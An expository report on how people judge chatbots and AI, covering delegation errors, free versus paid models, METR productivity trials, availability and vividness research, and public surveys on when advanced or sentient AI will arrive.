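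These beliefs can lead people to delegate too much. In the mathematical model by He and colleagues, a better chatbot can leave such a user worse off. Suppose the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best choice, and a user who decides without studying the details is typically off by 10, for a loss of 100. A chatbot is off by 22, but the user believes it is off by half as much. The expected loss from delegating then seems to be 11², or 121, so the user decides alone. An update reduces the chatbot's error to 18. The expected loss from delegating now seems to be 9², or 81, so the user delegates, and the actual loss rises from 100 to 18², or 324.

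The experiment does not show how often this happens, because participants predicted choices but did not delegate any. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without reasoning or information about the person it was choosing for. A newer chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations might make choices that suit them better. The average prediction could also become more accurate as models change, and on some problems it was already closer to other models' choices.

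People's tendency to expect a chatbot to share their preferences may be harder to correct. A study by He and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who used AI more often did this less. Better models will not remove the problem either, as long as they give different users the same answer. For example, Erin would give a stranger 10 tokens and Frank would give 50. If each expects the chatbot to give what they would, at least one of them is wrong.

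## Free versions, newer models and longer practice

People who try a chatbot learn only about the model they used, so the fourth premise holds only if their conclusions are about that model. Several people in and around the AI industry argue that most users judge all of AI by a free or outdated version they have tried. If that is right, people's beliefs should become more accurate with newer models and more practice.

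### Judging AI by a free or old version

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, wrote in December 2023 that he increasingly thought OpenAI, by giving away its weaker model, was causing people to miss why a minority of users found AI so important (quoted in Willison, 2023). Almost everyone in his audiences raised a hand when he asked who had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one did when he asked who used GPT-4, which ChatGPT then offered only to subscribers.

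Shumer (2026), who co-founded an AI company, wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* that free versions of chatbots were more than a year behind paid ones. In the essay, which spread widely that February, he compared judging AI by the free version to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He thought paying was not enough, because the apps often default to a faster, weaker model and most people only ask quick questions. He agreed that people who found ChatGPT unreliable in 2023 had been right at the time.

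Even the best model may not impress everyone, because models have improved faster in some fields than in others. When an AI company trains a model to program, software can check whether the code works, but it can't check a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague in the same way. Businesses also pay well for programming, which gives AI companies a reason to improve it first. A subscriber who asks for recipes may therefore notice little change between models, while a programmer with the same subscription hands over work that used to take days.

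Both explanations fit the division that Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described in July 2026, in which AI feels like a revolution to power users and like a better search bar to the average person. But if the free version is the problem, people who upgrade should quickly change their minds, whereas if the problem is uneven progress, those who upgrade and keep asking the same kinds of question should be about as unimpressed as before. Axios reported that the most common use of chatbots among Americans was searching for basic information, which suggests that an upgrade alone would leave many people's impressions much the same.

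### How far the free version lags

Experts disagree about the size of the gap between free and paid AI. In February 2026, Eadicicco reported for CNN in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* that James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, did not see a big difference. One reason is that companies keep moving advanced features into their free versions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free version to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid one to a seasoned intern.

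Later releases support Landay on the age of the model, since free users waited weeks rather than a year for GPT-6. In August, free users of ChatGPT received a "thinking" button and a new default model, according to Sina's *OpenAI：ChatGPT免费用户默认模型更新，文字互动不受限* (2026). OpenAI released its first GPT-6 models to paying customers in September and began bringing GPT-6 to free users' ordinary chats on 8 October, as OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026) reported. Free users had been able to use a version of it in the desktop app since 22 September, according to Tamindir's *ChatGPT'nin Cevapları Değişiyor*.

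However, they did not get the same model. The free plan and the cheap Go plan run GPT-6 Luna, the Plus plan and higher plans run GPT-6 Sol, and the most demanding reasoning option on the Pro plan uses GPT-6 Astra. In September, Financial Express' *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to masses with Sol, Luna* described Luna as a lightweight model for quick answers and Sol as close to Astra in accuracy. That description may not fit the versions in ordinary chat, which OpenAI tuned separately. Tamindir noted in October that the difference between the two chat versions was unclear.

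The gap is easier to see in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of just answering questions. In February, Anthropic's Cowork agent required a subscription of at least $20 a month. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI had extended its agents, called dots, to subscribers paying the same price. A dot monitors a user's email and calendar for changes and browses websites on its own remote computer. OpenAI did not say whether free users would get one.

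Landay and Shumer may therefore both be partly right. Someone on the free plan can form a fair idea of how ChatGPT answers everyday questions, but learns almost nothing about agents. Shumer's main example was an agent that built and tested an app while he was away from his computer for four hours. Some experts doubted that even paid products could do what he described, and he had been vague about the model and the app.

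Most people who use ChatGPT have the free version, though the share who pay has grown. The table uses figures collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The first two counts of paying users are press estimates, and the last two come from OpenAI.

| | Weekly users | Paying users | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 300 million | 15.5 million | 5% |
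| Mid-2025 | 700 million | 35 million | 5% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 59 million | 7% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million | 8% |

The February figure combines 50 million consumers and 9 million business users. Counting only the consumers gives a little over 5%, in line with The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. The share who use a better model than the free one may be smaller than the share who pay, because Go subscribers pay for higher limits but get GPT-6 Luna.

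These figures do not show that the free version gives people a low opinion of AI. Mollick and Shumer concluded that from talking to people and did not measure what free and paying users believe. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people overestimated how often GPT-3.5 was right, and free ChatGPT ran on that model when Mollick asked for a show of hands. Users can easily overrate the model they have while underrating the best one available, because correcting each mistake requires different evidence.

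### How fast an impression ages

Some accurate impressions go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive environments that people can solve. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup for comparing models. Someone who correctly concluded in March that AI could not do such tasks would have been wrong to think so in September.

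Everyday abilities probably improve more slowly than these test scores. Scores can rise a long way on a test where every model starts close to zero, but a chatbot that already writes a decent letter can only get somewhat better at it. The scores also come from the best models of the day, which most people do not use.

The free version changes quickly too. Its default model changed in August and again in October, so an impression users formed in July was at least two models out of date by November.

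Users' old impressions of chatbots can still be right about particular weaknesses. Incorrect information and bad recommendations were the most stable kind of failure in LifeVal's comparison of models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, so a user who learned in February to check a chatbot's facts had no reason to stop in October. It is riskier to rely on Shumer's claim that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. A user who did so without testing the new model would replace an outdated impression with a guess, and some updates have made models worse at particular tasks.

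### What heavy users get wrong

Many people who say the public underestimates AI would benefit if the public used it more. Shumer works in the industry, and in 2024 he apologized after researchers accused him of exaggerating his own model's performance. Menlo Ventures, which estimated in 2025 that only 3% of AI users paid for it, invests in Anthropic. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Shumer that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his other conclusions irresponsible.

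People who use AI constantly and have no financial interest in it can also misjudge what it does for them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and most had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models.

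The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. At the end, the programmers estimated how much AI had changed their speed. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

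| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

After weeks of work with and without AI, the programmers had barely changed their minds about AI, and they were wrong about whether it saved time at all. They could still tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

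Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. The researchers found no clear sign that people got faster during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

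The trial is limited evidence about lay users. It was small, with a 95% interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39%, and it covered large projects that the programmers knew extremely well, which left little for AI to add. It also measured beliefs about time saved, not about which answers were wrong. A beginner using AI for an unfamiliar task might actually save time, but would have even less idea how long the task would take without it.

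#### What happened with newer tools

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. When they could use AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

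AI probably saved more time than the study measured, because the programmers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the effect, but thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

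The belief that AI saves programmers 20% of their time may therefore have become roughly true within a year of METR finding it false. The tools improved, so this does not show that programmers had learned to judge them. Anyone who still cites the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current AI makes the mistake Shumer complains about, though they rely on a careful experiment rather than a few tries on the free version.

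#### Larger claims from heavier users

In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. The answers may differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data that a simple chart could show.

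People who used AI more reported larger gains in value. They may have learned to get more out of it, people who benefit more may use it more, or enthusiasts may overestimate more. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but METR had some reason to suspect overestimation. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

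METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that the staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates. If so, learning about a common error may help people correct for it, but the staff may also have overcorrected, or had work for which AI was less useful.

Some heavy users may still be right that their gains are large. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with him. Heavy users can overstate their gains and still be closer to the truth than someone who thinks AI is useless.

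### Views before and after working with AI

Practice seems to change some beliefs more than others. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked university students for their views of generative AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after they wrote one-page research proposals in teams. Each team wrote a first version and revised it a week later. The analysis of views covers the 19 students assigned to teams that worked with AI, not all of whom answered both questionnaires.

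| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness for research tasks | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| Trust in its suggestions | 2.73 | 2.93 |
| Speed-up of developing ideas | 3.53 | 3.21 |
| Effort needed to refine its output | 3.60 | 3.21 |
| Confidence in using it for research | 3.71 | 3.50 |

By the end, the students thought that AI was more helpful and needed less correction than they had expected, but that it saved less time. In the METR trial, by contrast, programmers hardly revised their estimates of the time saved.

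The changes are small enough to be due to chance. With so few students, the average would fall by about 0.2 points if three or four of them each moved one step down the scale. The before and after averages also include different people, and the answer options for confidence changed between the two questionnaires.

It is also unclear whether the new views were more accurate. On a five-point scale, human reviewers scored the proposals written with AI an average of 0.04 points higher than those from teams without it, with an uncertainty range of 0.31 points lower to 0.40 points higher. AI could have helped without making the proposals better than those of students who helped each other. The teams also mostly worked on different questions, so the comparison is a poor check on the students' opinions.

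### What practice can teach

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that as people continue using ChatGPT, they use it more often and for a wider range of tasks. This is the company's own account of its product, but if it is right, experienced users have more chances than beginners to encounter the chatbot's weaknesses.

Users learn from practice only if they find out how well the chatbot did. Some everyday tasks make this easy. A person who asks how to change a phone setting will know within a minute whether the instructions work, and someone who asks for a summary of a report they have just read can compare the two. A pension question is much less instructive, because the consequences of a wrong answer may not appear for decades. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application letter gets feedback sooner, but a rejection could be due to the letter, the applicant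 or a stronger competitor.

Users may also be able to see whether a chatbot's output works without knowing whether it saved them time. The programmers in the METR trial could run their code to check that it worked, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. They had written down a forecast for each task, but this did not help much because they had nothing to compare it with. A user who writes a similar report every week could get a rough comparison by tossing a coin each time to decide whether to use the chatbot, and recording the hours. This takes discipline, and the second METR trial suggests that people who like the tool would resent the weeks without it.

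Frequent updates make learning harder still. ChatGPT's default free model changed in August and again nine weeks later, in October. Someone who gave it the same kind of task twice a week would have made 18 tries in that time. If the model failed 5% of the time, the user would have a 40% chance of seeing no failure before the next model arrived. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require 59 tries, which would take almost seven months. Some of what users learn about one model may still apply to the next, since the two may share weaknesses, but users can't tell which ones without trying again.

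Researchers have improved people's judgements by giving them information they don't get in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues showed people an AI system's true scores, Dreyfuss and Raux showed them whether each choice between a person and the AI had succeeded, and Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of answers to the model's confidence. The systems did not change during any of the three experiments.

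Training people to use a tool is a less promising way to teach them its limits. Becker and colleagues gave their programmers live training in Cursor and checked that they could use it, yet the programmers still misjudged its effect. The trial did not compare trained with untrained people, so the programmers might have done worse without the training. Lay users could adopt a more useful habit from people who test models, which is to keep a dozen or so questions from their own lives that they know the answers to and ask them again whenever the model changes.

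## Salience and vividness

People also judge AI by what happens to others, such as a lawyer being penalized for citing invented cases or a friend getting a strange answer. One such case may influence them more than fifty uneventful requests of their own. Psychologists explain this with salience, vividness and availability, three ideas that are easy to confuse.

Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings and draws attention. The textbook *How We Use Our Expectations* gives unusual, colourful and moving things as examples. Vividness is how concrete, emotionally engaging and close at hand a piece of information is, regardless of what surrounds it. People judge by availability when they estimate how common or likely something is from how easily they can recall examples.

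A red banner announcing that a chatbot's usage limit resets at 5 p.m. is salient but not vivid, and it stops being salient if the page fills with other red banners. A colleague's story about a chatbot recipe that filled her kitchen with smoke is vivid, but a listener may still forget it before he has to decide whether to trust a recipe.

### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973) that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can find examples. Someone estimating the local divorce rate, for instance, might think of divorced acquaintances. This often works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. People can also judge how easily examples would come to mind without listing them. In one test, participants took seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories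 they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually named.

The shortcut fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people tried to write down the names and recalled, on average, 12.3 of the 19 famous ones but only 8.4 of the 20 others.

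People make similar mistakes about real dangers. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people thought that accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. One likely reason is that people talk about murders more.

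Even a person who remembered every news report perfectly would overestimate how common murder is compared with suicide if journalists covered a larger share of murders. News about AI may likewise lead people to overestimate or underestimate chatbots. Journalists report invented court cases and solutions to famous mathematics problems because they make good stories, but they don't report that a chatbot correctly answered a question about a parking permit. Someone who knows chatbots mainly from the news may therefore hear a lot about their extreme failures and successes but little about how they handle ordinary tasks.

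### Ease of recall and amount recalled

*Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990) gives two possible explanations for the famous-names result. People may have noticed how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may have remembered more of them. Someone who remembers twelve women and eight men has a sensible reason to say that the list contained more women.

To separate the two explanations, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 female students at a German university to describe either six or twelve times they had behaved assertively or unassertively. Most people could easily think of six but struggled to find twelve. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a 10-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more assertive.

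| | After describing assertive behaviour | After describing unassertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Six examples | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Twelve examples | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who described twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than students who described six. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that the students took the difficulty of finding twelve examples as a sign that such behaviour was not typical of them. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) note that people who judged by the number of examples would have rated themselves as more assertive after describing twelve.

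The pattern fell just short of statistical significance in this small experiment. It was significant in a second experiment with 158 students, but the differences were only about half a point on a 9-point scale. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a third experiment in which participants could blame distracting music for their difficulty recalling examples. These participants rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve examples than after six, so they apparently stopped treating the difficulty as information about themselves.

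If ease of recall affects judgements of chatbots in the same way, a user asked to name two of a chatbot's mistakes may do so easily and conclude that it is unreliable, while one asked to name twelve may run out and conclude that mistakes are rare. But the finding is in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative American sample. Only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. It is therefore safer to assume that people's judgements depend on which examples they remember than that the feeling of ease has a separate effect. Either explanation is consistent with the famous-names result.

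### Imagining what has not happened

People have no past examples to recall when they judge the likelihood of something that has never happened, such as the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every job. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge such events by making up stories that lead from the present to the event. They consider the event very unlikely or impossible if they can't think of a reasonable story, and probable if one story is especially compelling. A compelling story may also make it harder for them to think of stories that end differently.

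This would mean that a film can distort viewers' forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman expect many readers to have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about one. They present this as a common experience, but none of their ten studies tested it. The idea later became known as the simulation heuristic. The *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* suggests that the heuristic may even have helped Kahneman and Tversky persuade their own readers, who could easily imagine themselves in the problems described.

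Details make a scenario easier to picture, but each added detail that isn't certain makes it less likely. Suppose a story about AI taking over a company's accounts has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step sounds plausible, but the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The broader claim that AI will somehow take over the accounts is at least as likely as this story, even though it is harder to picture.

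A limited imagination can also make people expect too little. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Kates of land managers on flood plains. The largest losses these managers thought worth worrying about seemed to be those from floods they had recently experienced. Similarly, someone who knows AI only as a tool for drafting emails may find it hard to imagine a system that runs a laboratory, and so may consider one unlikely.

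Some evidence suggests that imagining things affects people's views. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) cites research in which messages were more persuasive when people were told to use their imagination. But a message can persuade people without changing how likely they think something is. For example, a person who imagines owning a car may want it more without thinking it any less likely to break down.

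### Whether vivid information carries more weight

In 1980, the psychologists Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid information affects people's conclusions more than dull information does. They called information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the person in time, in space or through the senses. According to Smith and Shaffer's *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Nisbett and Ross attributed the effect to people paying more attention to vivid information, going over it more often in their minds and remembering it more easily.

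Nisbett and Ross thought that vividness led people to give single cases too much weight. One of their examples is a person who responds to statistics on smoking by mentioning a heavy smoker they knew who lived to 99. One case should usually change an estimate very little. If 100 of 1,000 people surveyed received bad advice from a chatbot, the rate is 10%, and adding a friend who also received bad advice raises it to about 10.1%.

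Experiments gave this intuitive theory little support. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise report that vividness often had no effect on people's attitudes, and sometimes made them more favourable and sometimes less.

Taylor and Thompson suspected that vivid messages showed little advantage in experiments partly because of the laboratory setting. Participants usually have nothing to look at except the message, so even a dull one gets their full attention. At home, a dull message has to compete with everything else on the screen. In 1993, Frey and Eagly tested this explanation by letting some participants attend to whatever they liked. If the explanation were right, the vivid message would have persuaded these participants more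 than the plain one, but it persuaded them less. A second experiment gave the same result.

Frey and Eagly thought the vivid images had distracted people from the argument. Smith and Shaffer point to a message arguing that airlines should not publicize terrorist threats. Its vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Readers who picture such a person threatening their flight will probably want to be told about the threat, contrary to the message's argument.

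Smith and Shaffer then had 45 students read health messages. The plain version said that alcohol slows people's reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while another said that reactions slow "to a snail's pace". Students found the two vivid versions about equally vivid. They remembered an average of 6.5 arguments from the version with the bloody accidents, but only 4.2 from both the snail version and the plain one. Vivid images therefore helped students remember arguments only when the images supported the point. The experiment did not measure persuasion.

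#### The combined evidence

Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. The percentages in the table show how often a randomly chosen reader of the vivid message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the dull one, assuming that responses follow a bell curve. If vividness made no difference, the percentage would be 50%.

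| | Average effect, in standard deviations | Vivid reader more persuaded | Effect without outliers | Vivid reader more persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.31 | 59% | 0.17 | 55% |
| Intentions | 0.39 | 61% | 0.22 | 56% |

Even these modest figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect and did not give the averages needed for the calculation. They also found that small studies with large effects were overrepresented in their plots, although a formal test was not significant.

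A small effect would also explain why Taylor and Thompson found so little evidence of one. The average experiment in the meta-analysis had about 176 participants. If half read each version and the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size has about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. Someone who reviewed such experiments one by one would see no significant difference in most of them.

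The meta-analysis is less helpful for explaining when vividness works. Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, as Nisbett and Ross would expect, but only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions reported how much people remembered. Whether the images matched the argument made no detectable difference, so Smith and Shaffer's explanation may not apply widely.

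People may also overestimate how much vivid messages influence others. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, although the vivid messages changed their own attitudes no more. A viewer who is sure that a striking AI video will change everyone's mind could be making the same mistake.

### Stories and statistics

A story about one person is a common way to make information vivid. Freling et al. (2014) distinguish anecdotal information, which describes a specific case, from statistical information, which summarizes a series of cases in numbers. Giving the two equal weight is a mistake even if both are true, because the statistics contain more evidence.

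In the meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola, personal testimonials affected people's intentions more than other kinds of vividness, such as concrete words, but had no clear advantage in changing attitudes. The result for intentions comes from only five experiments, and the testimonials were compared with neutral information, not always with statistics. Intentions are also a poor guide to beliefs about risk. A smoker may decide to quit after hearing a patient's story without changing their estimate of how many smokers fall ill.

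#### One victim or many

Researchers compared stories and statistics about AI harms in an experiment with 1,794 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant read one short text about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. Some read about a single victim, while others read statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the texts with ChatGPT in 2023 and edited them to keep the length and tone similar. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

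All the texts increased concern, and those about a single victim increased it more (p = 0.016). The difference was small. If half the participants read each version, that p-value implies a gap of at most about 0.11 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen reader of a single-victim story would be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the statistics only about 53% of the time.

To find out why the single-victim stories worked better, the researchers also asked how vivid the texts were and how controllable the risk seemed. They attributed 0.04 of the total 0.06 difference to vividness and almost nothing to control. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

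In their write-up, the main text says that participants found the single-victim stories more vivid, but a figure caption says the opposite. The reported coefficients support the main text. The statistical versions produced less concern, and the part of this difference attributed to vividness was in the same direction. The caption could be right only if more vivid texts made people less worried, which would contradict the researchers' conclusion.

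The evidence that vividness caused the extra concern is weaker than the evidence that the single-victim stories did, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a type of victim but not to a level of vividness. Readers may have called a story vivid because it worried them. The remaining 0.02 is also uncertain enough that the stories could have had a sizeable effect through some other route.

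The most compelling text described a single victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was the only text about a hypothetical future event, since the others came from news reports. An imagined case can therefore worry people at least as much as a real one. But the nerve agent was also a deadlier harm than mistaken facial recognition, so the experiment does not show that the text was more compelling because its case was hypothetical.

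People can also become more concerned without changing their beliefs about what will happen. Two people may both think there is a 5% chance of an attack with an AI-designed weapon, but one may worry more because she can picture the victim. Someone else may worry more because she has come to think that the attack is more likely or would do more harm, and a rating of concern cannot distinguish between these reasons. The rating also does not measure when people expect AI to become more capable. A person who reads about a deepfake victim may worry more about existing tools without expecting advanced AI any sooner.

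## What the public expects about the timing of advanced AI

Surveys about advanced AI ask about different things, such as a machine that has feelings, one that can do every job or one that people can no longer control. A product like ChatGPT might lead people to expect such machines sooner. The reasoning is that people judge how soon something will happen by how easily they can picture it, and a striking product makes advanced AI easier to picture, so the dates they expect move closer. Any of these three steps could fail. Someone who has seen robots with feelings in films can easily picture one and still think that nobody will ever build it. Someone else may use ChatGPT every day and only get better at picturing a writing aid.

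### Whether people expect sooner what they can easily picture

Tversky and Kahneman's idea about imagined events concerned how likely people think such events are, not when people expect them. But someone who comes to think an event is more likely in every future year should also give an earlier date for it.

A Swedish survey allows a rough test. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents chose whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to each of six developments. Only those who chose "will" then picked a period, from less than one year to more than 20 years. The table groups these periods and gives percentages of everyone who answered.

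| AI will lead to | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| A very large increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| A very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| A very large improvement in living standards | 20% | 16% | 4% | 60% |
| Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
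| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Two-thirds of the Swedish respondents thought AI would never lead to machines that escape human control, while most expected it to bring major medical advances within ten years. Yet most people could probably describe such machines, which are familiar from many films, more easily than a new treatment for cancer. People therefore don't judge when something will happen only by how easily they can picture it.

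A defender of the premise could reply that people's expectations about timing depend on how easily they can picture the steps from the present to the event. Someone who has read about AI that examines X-rays can see how it might lead to better medicine, but may not see how a chatbot could lead to a machine out of control. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that the researchers behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, won a Nobel Prize during the survey. But the announcement came less than two weeks before the survey closed, so it cannot account for much of the result. People may also have reasonably judged that medical advances require less capable AI than doing every job does.

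In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would first be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities. Although robots with feelings are common in fiction, 52% said AI would never have emotions. Only 6% said it would never have intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and 59% said it already had it.

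### Dates before and after ChatGPT

Before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Sentience Institute asked Americans to guess "how many years from now" robots or AIs would be sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that the median answer fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 years in April and May 2023, when 1,169 adults took part.

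The expected wait fell from ten years in 2021 to five years in 2023, but two years had passed, so the expected date moved only three years closer, from 2031 to 2028. The change was not statistically significant. Of 93 comparisons between the two years, nine were significant, including increases in how likely people thought sentient AI was within 100 years, how much they read or watched about AI, and how far they thought existing AI could think analytically. These three increases would be expected if the claim about vivid products were true, but people who had simply learned more about AI might have answered the same way.

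The survey's answer codes could also have produced part of the three-year shift. In 2021, people had to enter 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023, the survey swapped these codes. Anyone who entered 0 in 2021 to mean "zero years from now" would have been counted as answering "never". The median excludes "never" answers, so this mistake would have made the 2021 figure too high.

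Leaving out people who answer "never" can also hide a real shift. Suppose five people are asked when sentient AI will arrive, and they answer 5 years, 10 years, 15 years, never and never. The median of the three dates is 10 years. One of the doubters then sees a striking product and changes their answer to 40 years, while the others keep theirs. The median is now 12.5 years, so the group appears to expect sentient AI later, although one more person now expects it and nobody has moved a date back.

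The share of people who think sentient AI is possible avoids this problem, and it barely changed. In 2021, 35% of the sample thought it was possible, 24% thought it was not and 42% were unsure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports figures of 35%, 25% and 40% for late 2024, from a nationally representative sample of 1,099. The share who thought sentient AI already existed was 18% in 2021 and 17% in 2024. If ChatGPT had made sentient AI much easier to picture, it should have persuaded some of the doubters. But ChatGPT demonstrates writing better than it demonstrates feeling, and it may have changed people's expectations about other kinds of AI more.

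Many Americans had also had little contact with ChatGPT. In the 2024 sample, 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the experiences with AI that the survey listed. If ChatGPT changed these people's expectations, it did so through the news or other people.

People with more experience of AI do not seem to expect more of it, at least regarding sentience. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Of these, 64% had had a conversation with an AI, but only 11% thought that sentient AI already existed. The Prolific sample was also more educated and less religious, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. In Sweden, among the third of respondents who expected uncontrollable superintelligence at all, those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly gave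 slightly later dates for it, but the correlation was weak (0.14).

### What the public and AI researchers expect of each other

Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They mainly asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Some people in each group gave a probability for each of three years, and others gave a year for each of three probabilities. The figures in the table are medians.

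| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year by which the probability reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it reaches 90% | 2075 | 2100 |
| Probability that it never happens | 25% | 10% |

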